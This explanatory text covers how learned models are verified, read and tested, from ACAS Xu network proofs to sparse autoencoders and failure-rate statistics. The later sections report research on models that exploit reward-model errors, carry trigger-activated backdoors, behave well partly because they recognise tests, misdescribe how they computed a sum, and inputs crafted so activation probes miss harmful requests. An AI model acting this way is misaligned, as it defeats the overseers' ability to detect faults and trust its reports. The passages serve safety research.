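Simulations are also useful. The ACAS X team simulated encounters and found a case of harmful "do not climb" advice independently of the theorem.

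Jeannin and colleagues suggested also using the formula during flight. A small program would check each advisory before the pilot heard it and replace any that violated the formula with a safe one, if one existed. Under the model's assumptions, the pilot would then get unsafe advice only when there was no safe alternative, whatever the table contained. The same kind of program could check a neural network's advisories, given a formula for them.

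### Replacing the table with 45 networks

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, advises the aircraft to turn left or right instead of climbing or descending. Its table needs more than 2 gigabytes, and certified aircraft computers have limited memory, so engineers trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove properties of these networks in *Reluplex*.

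There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, rounded to one of a few values. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance between the aircraft, their directions and their speeds. It scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 weights, and all 45 together take up less than 3 megabytes.

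So the drone's store is now hundreds of times smaller, but it is harder to read because a weight, unlike a table entry, doesn't correspond to a single situation. The networks also give answers for every situation between the table's points, and nobody computed those answers from the model. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but as Katz and colleagues point out, such tests can't rule out bad advice from a network somewhere between the tested cases.

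### Splitting a unit into cases

Each hidden unit in these networks is a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. It adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or 0 if it is negative. Once we know whether a ReLU is on (passing on its total) or off (giving 0), we can describe it with a linear equation, which computers handle well.

Take a network with one input x and two hidden ReLUs, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues. The first ReLU receives x, the second receives −x, and the output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. A quick attempt is to note that neither ReLU can exceed 1, so the output can't exceed 2. That is true but too weak, because it allows for both units reaching 1 at once. A solver that splits the units into cases looks for a violation in each:

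| First ReLU | Second ReLU | What this requires | Output | Can it exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x = 0 | 0 | No |
| On | Off | x is between 0 and 1 | x | No |
| Off | On | x is between −1 and 0 | −x | No |
| Off | Off | x = 0 | 0 | No |

No case contains a violation, so the property holds for every x in the range, including values nobody tried. If we had asked whether the output stays below 0.5, the second case would have given a counterexample, such as x = 0.8.

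Two units make four cases, and every further unit doubles the number. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is *NP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as the yes-or-no puzzles that SAT solvers work on. A ReLU can encode a rule from such a puzzle, such as "at least one of a, b and c is true". If each is 1 when true and 0 when false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it doesn't. Any of those puzzles can be turned into a question about a network by combining such pieces, so a method that was fast for all networks would also be fast for all the puzzles. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

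Verifying a particular network can still be feasible. Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, starts with a trial solution in which some ReLUs have the wrong output, and repairs them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. It also tracks the highest and lowest values each ReLU can have. If these limits show that a ReLU's input must be positive, the ReLU is on and needs no splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

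Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Some apply to most of the networks and others to only one.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
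| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| If the other aircraft is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |
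| Three other properties of consistent advice | 1 each | Proved |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total and 1.5 million splits.

The two false properties had different causes. Engineers decided that the 35 networks were behaving acceptably, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, and this can outweigh "clear of conflict" even when the other aircraft is far away. The specification therefore needed correcting. The other failure was a real disagreement between a network and the table. The engineers had already seen signs of it in simulations and planned to fix it by retraining the network, whose other properties would then have to be proved again.

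None of these properties guarantees that a drone following this advice will not collide. Proving that requires combining the network with a model of how aircraft move, as Katz and colleagues suggested. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* reports an attempt with a much smaller network, with two hidden layers of 16 units. The method divides the possible situations into 23.2 million cells and picks out 185,000 critical ones. If the network acts safely in all the critical cells, it avoids every collision. The solver could prove safe action in only 21,400 of these cells, about 12%.

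### How far the tools reach

Verification tools have improved since Reluplex, and researchers compare them in an annual contest called VNN-COMP. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The organisers ran the tools on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before seeing the final problems.

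Many current tools first calculate rough limits on the output, like the limit of 2 in the two-unit example, and split units into cases only where those limits are too loose. This works best when the question covers a small range of inputs, because most units then stay on or stay off throughout. The contest has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But the question there is whether slight changes to one given photograph can change its label, while the questions about ACAS Xu cover whole regions of airspace. A language model with a trillion weights is about 7,000 times as large as VGG-16, and users can type anything into it.

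Proofs also usually treat a network's weights and totals as exact numbers, while the computer running the network rounds them. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A different processor may add the same numbers in a different order, so a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the program on board.

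In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that people can exploit rounding errors in a running neural network. They found inputs on which a running image classifier broke a guarantee that a verifier had given. The solver can also make rounding errors. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated error and restored its equations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues say that this does not guarantee correct answers. Rounding errors are usually tiny, and a proof can allow for them by showing that the property holds with some margin. This makes the proof harder, but it is an engineering problem with known approaches.

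### What would a proof about a language model say?

Suppose a perfect verifier could instantly answer any exact question about a model with a trillion weights. An aircraft engineer could use it to check whether a system ever allows a near collision, which is defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For a language model, we would want to check whether it ever gives a harmful answer, but nobody can state that question exactly enough for the verifier to use.

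People could ask narrower questions, such as whether any input makes the model output a particular password. But a model that passed might still spell the password backwards or describe it in French. People could also ask whether replacing a word with a synonym ever changes a refusal into an answer, but this tests only consistency, so a model that helped with every attack would also pass.

Another option is to train a second network to score answers for harm, and to ask whether the first can ever produce an answer that scores above some limit. This question is precisely defined, but as with error bounds that rely on a model's labels, the result would be only as good as the scoring. The second network would have to be right about every possible answer, including those unlike anything in its training data, where such a network is most likely to be wrong.

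So faster solvers would address at most half of the problem. For now, exact specifications are more useful for setting limits around a language model, such as which files a program lets it open, than for specifying what it should write.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

One response to the problem of size is to work out how a network does its task and base the proof on that explanation. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tried this with small transformers they had trained to pick the largest number in a short list. Language models are networks of the same general type.

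There are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and the simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on all of them. Suppose researchers find that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and then copies whichever number gets the most attention. They can measure how much more attention each number gets than each smaller one, which takes only about 2,000 comparisons. If they can also show that, for most lists, the other parts of the network can never change the result by more than this margin, they have proved a minimum accuracy without running the network on every list.

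Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations of how it works gave better guarantees. Proofs are therefore a useful test of an explanation, because a wrong one won't yield a short proof with a strong guarantee.

The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. No explanation accounts for every weight, and a proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever is left unexplained. The leftover effects mostly cancel out in practice, but without a reason why they must, the proof has to add up their worst-case sizes. The total grows with each step in the calculation, which weakens the guarantee.

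Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method later that year to networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. Their proof ran three times as fast as checking every pair, and for 45% of the networks it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. Earlier explanations of the same kind of network had given no useful guarantee. This is real progress in understanding those networks, but the speedup was only threefold, on a problem that a computer can check completely, and the result is still far from a proof about a language model. Both tasks also have exact right answers, so neither study needed a way to specify good behaviour.

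### Estimating how often a model will fail

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has largely stopped demanding proof. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes the current plan. ARC wants to use a model's weights to estimate the probability that it will do something catastrophic, instead of waiting for it to fail in a test, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

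Testing is a poor way to measure very rare failures. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, a tester would need about 3 billion random trials without a failure. A model trying to deceive its testers could also behave well in all of them. ARC therefore wants *mechanistic* estimates, which never assume that unexamined behaviour will resemble examined behaviour. The researcher admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example from arithmetic.

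Suppose each whole number from 1 to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want to estimate the average score. We check 1,000 numbers and get 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, a total of +40. Someone who relies on sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones, and divides 40 by 1,000 to get 0.04. The mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that the scores are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The checked numbers then give no information about the rest, so the estimated total for all 2³⁰ numbers is still +40, and the estimated average is about 0.00000004.

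This estimate could be badly wrong, since nobody has proved that the scores are unrelated in the required sense. ARC is betting that whenever such an assumption fails, it fails for a reason that someone could find and add to the estimator's input. In a neural network, the reasons would be structure that training has put into the weights.

The best evidence so far concerns networks without such structure. ARC's algorithm uses the weights of a multilayer perceptron, a simple network of stacked layers, to estimate its average output on random inputs. It calculates each layer's statistics from those of the previous layer, without running the network on samples. Averaged over random choices of the weights, it needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy. But a trained network's weights are not random, and dangerous behaviour would be part of what training added.

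To deal with this, ARC wants to watch the structure appear during training. Cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything practical from its code except what it does. If a network's weights could hide something this way, inspecting the finished weights would fail in the worst case, but a record of how training produced them might still help.

Knowing the learning algorithm would not be enough. AlphaZero, a network that plays board games, learned only by playing against itself, so a short file containing the rules of the games, the training program and a random seed in principle determines all its weights. But the obvious way to learn anything about AlphaZero's play from this file is to repeat the entire training. The researcher suggests that an estimator might need a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

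Nobody has made this part of the plan work. ARC does not yet have a non-trivial example of structure that it fully understands and can give to an estimator, and the researcher says continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag. ARC also has to estimate which inputs a model will receive in use, and the researcher accepts that it can only learn this from samples.

Even a perfect estimator would need a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or their effects on the world, as good or bad. The researcher writes that people have tried for years, and perhaps millennia, to find a concise set of mathematical rules that captures morality, without success. The researcher thinks the most plausible substitute is an AI that leaves hard questions to the later judgement of the person it is helping. The AI would have to improve that person's situation without manipulating their judgement,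 and ARC has not worked out how to train for this. The researcher calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

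## Studies of people and tools reading the learned store

ARC wants an algorithm to read a network's weights. For older kinds of store, people did the reading themselves, and Donald Michie, who built MENACE, spent years studying what makes that possible. In 1982 he published a sequel to his matchbox paper. Machine learning usually aims to make stored information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver. Michie added that users should be able to understand it.

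### The human window

One of Michie's main examples was an endgame table by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, which gave the best move in each of about four million positions with king and queen against king and rook. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against the table. With correct play they could have won from every position they faced, but they failed to win in many attempts. Players learn to keep the king and rook together in this ending, but the table's moves repeatedly separated them.

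The masters wanted to know the strategy behind these moves, but according to *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984), neither Thompson nor the program could explain it. The table pairs each position with a move and contains nothing about plans or threats.

A program could also play this ending without a table, by searching every line of play to its end. It could print a full justification for each move, but the printout might cover a hundred million positions. A system can therefore be opaque because it stores too much or because it computes too much. Michie called the range between these extremes the *human window*. The window is narrow because, by Michie and Johnston's figures, a person can hold about seven items in short-term memory and make about 18 mental distinctions a second.

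In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino distinguish between being able to carry out a program by hand and being able to see why it works. A program is in the human window if a person can do both.

| Way of playing the ending | Can a person carry it out? | Can a person see why it works? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the position in a table of four million moves | Yes, as with a telephone directory | No |
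| Match the kind of position to a move | Yes | Yes |
| Match the kind of position to a short-term goal, then search a few moves ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Search every line to the end of the game | No | Yes |

A learning algorithm resembles the last row, because a programmer can read it in an afternoon but could never carry out the training by hand. A large trained network falls outside the window at both ends, because it stores far more than Thompson's table and also computes a great deal. Mistral Large 4 uses about 49 billion of its parameters for each token. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than 1,500 years to produce one token, and would not know what any of the intermediate numbers meant.

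Michie and Johnston worried most about systems that people have to supervise. If an air traffic control system suddenly sends flights to another city, the supervisors need to know whether it has found a clever plan or broken down, and a correct but inexplicable decision looks the same as a fault. Michie and Johnston gave the same warning about air defence and nuclear power. They wanted operators to be able to ask such systems for reasons, and to reject bad ones.

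Their evidence came from industrial accidents and failures. A Dutch steel company automated a rolling mill in 1975, and output fell. The operators didn't understand the control program and sometimes left their posts or stepped in too late. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators faced between 100 and 200 alarms within a few minutes, more than they could use. Both cases show how badly people supervise a machine they can't follow, although neither involved a learned store.

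Michie and Johnston were willing to give up some performance for transparency, reasoning that computers keep getting cheaper while human labour does not. They also doubted that a friendlier interface would help if the underlying program used no concepts a person could recognise. They suggested that factory robots should talk to one another in synthesized speech so that supervisors could listen in.

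### An expert with all the answers

One objection to Michie's story is that Berliner and Day had no time to study the table. Michie's group tested whether an expert who did have time could learn an ending from a complete database. They chose king and two bishops against king and knight. Thompson's database had shown that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take them as many as 66 moves. Since the nineteenth century, players had believed that the side with the knight could often draw.

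The expert was John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call the world's foremost endgame scholar. He studied the ending, and the researchers later tested how well he could play it. He achieved only partial mastery.

The group then turned to king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions and which they considered even harder. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases of play. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to publish their comments. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had awed the grandmasters, but some may not have replied for other reasons, such as being busy.

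One expert's partial success is weak evidence about what people in general can learn from a database. But Roycroft had advantages that nobody has when assessing a neural network. His database was complete, each entry referred to a position he could set up on a board, and he could look up the right answer to any question about a move.

### Readable rules and unreadable trees

Expert systems, which became popular in the 1980s, were an attempt to build stores that fit the human window. Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, defined one as a knowledge-based source of advice and explanation. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, describes the usual design, in which a *knowledge base* holds rules such as "if the car battery is flat, conclude that the fan belt is loose", often with a degree of confidence. A separate program,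 the *inference engine*, applies the rules to each case. The user can ask which rules led to a conclusion, and an expert who disagrees with a rule can change it.

Writing the rules by hand was slow, however. Experts are good at making decisions but often can't explain how, and Shapiro reports that engineers were content to add one working rule a day. The largest hand-written rule bases had little more than 2,000 rules. He cites an estimate that a chess grandmaster knows some 50,000 patterns. If each pattern needed one rule, writing them all at that rate would take about 200 working years.

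The alternative was to learn the rules from examples. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 builds a *decision tree*, a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict. At each branch it picks the question that most reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a share p of the positions in a group are wins, the uncertainty in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If four of eight positions are wins, the uncertainty is 1 bit. One question splits the positions into two groups of four, one with three wins and the other with one, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.81 bits. Another question separates two of the wins from the other six positions, which leaves an average of 0.69 bits. ID3 uses this question first because it leaves less uncertainty, then repeats the process within each group.

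Gaines, in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, quotes Quinlan's account of a decision tree that ID3 produced from every position in one chess endgame. The tree was completely correct and ran efficiently, but chess experts could not understand it. Michie said there weren't even a few glimmers of sense in it, "just a total blackout". ID3 groups positions without regard to whether a chess player would group them that way. A person could have followed any single path through the tree one question at a time without understanding the tree as a whole.

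In a project on soya bean diseases, a program learned diagnostic rules that were more accurate than the rules researchers had obtained from an expert. The expert understood the learned rules and decided to use them in his teaching. Gaines says few others have had this experience.

To fix this, Shapiro had experts divide the problem before the program learned anything. He tried this on the chess endgame of king and pawn against king and rook, with the pawn one step from promotion. There are 209,718 legal positions with White to move, and White wins 129,825 of them. Experts split the question "does White win?" into nine smaller ones, such as whether Black has a good delayed skewer threat. ID3 then learned a separate tree for each, using at most seven facts about the position at a time. The nine trees had 122 nodes in total and gave the correct verdict for every position.

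Shapiro considered these rules understandable. Gaines found the nine trees fairly hard to follow even separately, and incomprehensible once he combined them into one. The combined tree gave the same verdicts but lacked the intermediate concepts that the experts had named, which fits Wentworth's view that labels are much of what makes a model look readable.

Gaines proposed a more compact format, in which a general rule covers most cases and others list the exceptions, as in "White wins unless the rook can't be captured safely and…". His program learned such a structure directly from the data, without the experts' division into nine problems. The result was about as simple as a version built from the nine problems, and its main rules were nearly the same. But the two versions handled some of the rare exceptions differently, perhaps because there were too few examples to show which facts mattered.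 This is a problem for safety assessment because assessors often care about rare cases.

Experts had also supplied the 36 facts that Gaines's program used to describe each position. The program had to combine concepts people already understood, whereas a neural network develops its own.

### Trials of what people understand

Gaines judged for himself whether his rules were easy to read. In 1988, Michie had suggested a stricter standard that makes readability measurable, which he called *ultra-strong* machine learning. It requires a program to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the same data on their own.

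Stephen Muggleton and colleagues carried out such a trial in 2018, using short logic programs that a computer had learned. In a typical program, X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. If the learner has data only about mothers and fathers, it may have to invent the concept "parent", which it will give a meaningless name such as p1.

The trial's participants could not work out the target concept from examples, but could apply it correctly once they had the machine's definition, which met Michie's standard. In a separate experiment, both a program's complexity and the presence of unnamed concepts affected how well people understood it. The effect of unnamed concepts is evidence that labels matter.

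In 2021 Lun Ai and colleagues, including Muggleton, showed that an explanation can also do harm. They taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses and gave some of them rules for winning that a machine had learned. The rules helped only if they were simple enough to absorb and took less mental effort to use than working out the move directly. When the rules didn't meet these conditions, participants did significantly worse than people who had learned without help. The two conditions closely match the two ends of Michie's window.

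These logic programs were only a few lines long, so the trials are weak evidence about whether anyone can understand a store with thousands of rules. But they show that an accurate explanation in plain symbols can leave its reader worse off. An assessor who receives a long explanation of a model should therefore test whether it helps people predict what the model does.

### Finding features in a neural network

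Researchers who study neural networks usually start with *activations*, the numbers that a network's units produce while it processes a text, rather than with individual weights. A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern across many units.

Suppose two units have to represent three concepts, using these patterns:

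| Concept | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the units read −0.4 and 0.7, the two numbers together match pattern B at a strength of 0.8, though neither identifies a concept alone. The three patterns add up to zero, so adding an equal amount of each doesn't change the readings. The same readings could also mean A at strength 1, B at 1.8 and C at 1. Researchers assume that only a few concepts are present at once, so they prefer B alone.

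A *sparse autoencoder* applies this assumption to a real network when nobody knows the patterns in advance. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each list of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here each d is a learned pattern, called a *feature*, each f is the strength of that feature (never negative), and b is a constant. Training reduces the error in rebuilding x plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, so most strengths are zero for any given text. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and suggests what it represents.

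The autoencoder is also a learned store of unlabelled numbers, so someone has to check the labels given to its features. It can only detect features that are active in the texts used to train it. Reading a network this way is therefore partly a form of output testing, because its results also depend on which inputs the researchers choose.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found up to 34 million features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held that feature at a high value, the model began describing itself as the bridge. This is better evidence than a label because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes. Another feature responded to security backdoors in computer code and to pictures of devices with hidden cameras, so "backdoor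 in code" would have been too narrow a label.

The features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations, but this measure doesn't show whether the missing part matters to the model's behaviour. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured that more directly in the same year by replacing the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

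The catalogue of features is also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Concepts that were rarer in the data were less likely to have their own features.

### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

A list of features shows what a model represents but not how it uses it. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps between a prompt and an answer:

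1. Train a replacement for part of each layer, built from features that are easier to label than the original units.
2. Run the original model on one prompt and record which features are active. Add a correction for whatever the replacement gets wrong, so that its output matches the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one and to the answer. This is simple arithmetic once the model's attention (the part that moves information between words) is held fixed.
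4. Remove the weak links and group similar features, leaving a diagram small enough to read.
5. Change some of the features inside the original model and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues studied the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". When writing a rhyming couplet, the model often activated features for the last word of the second line before starting that line.

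To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. An assessor who relied on that explanation would have been wrong about how the model calculates.

For some prompts, researchers can read a trained network well enough to predict what will happen when they change it. But the corrections in the second step can be large. In tests without them, the replacement chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues said their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also doesn't explain why attention moves information where it does, and each diagram covers only one prompt.

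### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

In several 2025 studies, researchers questioned whether these features belong to the network or to the tool. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. In one comparison, only about 30% of the features appeared in both versions. If the features were simply the network's own concepts, the two runs should have agreed much more often.

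Thomas Heap and colleagues ran the method on networks whose weights were random. The features scored similarly to those from trained networks on standard automatic measures of how well people or programs could describe them. A random network has learned nothing, so a good score doesn't show that a feature reflects learned knowledge. Some of what looks meaningful may come from the text passing through the network.

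Sparse autoencoder features have also done poorly in practical comparisons. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to build detectors of harmful intent in users' prompts, and compared these with a *linear probe*, which learns a weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompt it hadn't seen in training. The feature-based detectors did noticeably worse on the new kinds, and the team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders.

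Kenny Peng and colleagues replied that these comparisons test the wrong use. A probe is usually the better tool when people already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when they don't know what a model has learned and want a list of things to investigate. This defence is reasonable for safety work, where some of the most worrying faults are ones nobody thought to label. But a tool can be useful for suggesting possible faults without finding them all, and many of its suggestions may turn out to be harmless.

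### Finding a fault and ruling faults out

Partial reading of a model's weights has helped investigators find faults that researchers planted. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring systems used in training, even when this made its answers worse. For example, the model had learned that these systems gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Four teams who didn't know about this objective then investigated the model. The three with access to the weights and training data found it by using sparse autoencoders, talking to the model and searching the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find it. Because the successful teams had several kinds of evidence, the result doesn't show what reading the weights alone would have achieved.

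Linear probes can also help detect a specific fault. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models trained to misbehave only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. They built a probe from the difference between a model's activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe scored a prompt that would trigger the bad behaviour higher than one that wouldn't in more than 99% of comparisons. The researchers warned that the models' artificial training might have made the behaviour unusually easy to detect.

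Anthropic also used these methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. Researchers found internal representations associated with recognising that a situation was a test. When they suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the tests, which researchers could not have learned from the original scores alone.

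Researchers can show that a store contains something dangerous by finding a single example and confirming that it affects behaviour, without understanding the rest of the model. But they can't show that it contains nothing dangerous unless they have a reason to think their tools would have found any danger that was there.

If there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and a search would find the fault 60% of the time, then a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 0.04/0.94, or about 4%. A second search with the same tool may not help much, because it is likely to miss the same things. The 60% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for a fault that nobody planted. The missing London boroughs suggest that the real figure could be lower for rare knowledge.

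A fault may also be hard to find because someone has hidden it. Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that attackers could design inputs that keep a model's activations looking harmless. In one set of attacks, a probe's detection rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to zero, while the model still complied with about 90% of those requests. The cryptographers' results on undetectable planted flaws show that whoever trains a model may be able to hide a fault even more thoroughly.

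Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that reading a network's internals will not reliably detect a deceptive AI. He still thinks it is worth doing because it can catch failures that other methods miss. But he says finding no problem doesn't prove that a system is safe, because researchers can't tell whether the part of the network they haven't explained is harmless.

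## Testing outputs, and retraining with the same algorithm

People can test a network without understanding anything inside it. If the tests resemble real use, people can also estimate how often the network will fail, which researchers can't yet do by searching its features. But the estimate applies only to the learned knowledge in the network they tested. To find out what the learning algorithm tends to produce, they have to train again with the same algorithm and compare the results.

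### How many tests are enough

Suppose a store fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use. If a tester draws n inputs at random from the same source, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this chance at or below d, so that a store this bad would rarely pass, the tester needs about

n = ln(1/d) / p.

To be 99.9% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 690 tests without a failure. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million.

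The size of the store doesn't appear in this formula, so 690 tests are enough for a store of any size. The bounds on learning required about 10¹⁵ examples to give a trillion-parameter store the same 1% guarantee. Testing needs fewer because the tester draws the tests after the store is fixed, whereas the learning algorithm chooses a store after seeing its examples, so a bound on learning has to cover every store it might have chosen.

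Developers lose some of this advantage if they use the tests to choose between stores. If they train 1,000 stores and release one that passes, they need about 1,380 tests for the same guarantee. If they keep adjusting a store until it passes, the tests become training data and the formula no longer applies.

The formula also assumes that someone can judge every answer correctly. A language model can produce 3 million answers fairly quickly, but a person who judged one a minute would need about 25 working years. Drawing the tests from real use is even harder, because nobody has next year's questions and attackers don't choose their questions at random. Three million tests would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one question in a billion, but anyone who finds such a question can ask it repeatedly.

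### Failures too rare to test for

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center applied this kind of calculation to programs that control aircraft and nuclear reactors. They considered a common target for such programs, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which is about one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, a single failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

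Engineers could try to extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Testing is more practical for a system that receives few inputs and can process them quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month would need only 16 days of tests at a tenth of a second each. A developer can also test a language model quickly by running many copies at once, but the model may have many users. If a chatbot has a billion conversations a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day.

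Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

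### A hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, investigated how much we can learn about one trained model by testing another. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples, and they differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer.

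On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, HANS, to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. This often works on ordinary text, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this, the copies scored between 0.0% and 66.2%, and guessing would score 50%.

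| First sentence | Does this follow? (No) | Worst copy | Best copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Someone who tested only one copy on the second kind of sentence could have concluded that this training teaches BERT a fair amount of grammar or almost none, depending on the copy. On the third kind, a single copy would have been representative, because all the copies failed.

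McCoy and colleagues think training can reach many sets of weights that fit the examples about equally well, so small random differences determine which one it reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this. The copies that handled word overlap fairly well and the copies that failed badly lie in different "basins", regions of low error separated by higher error.

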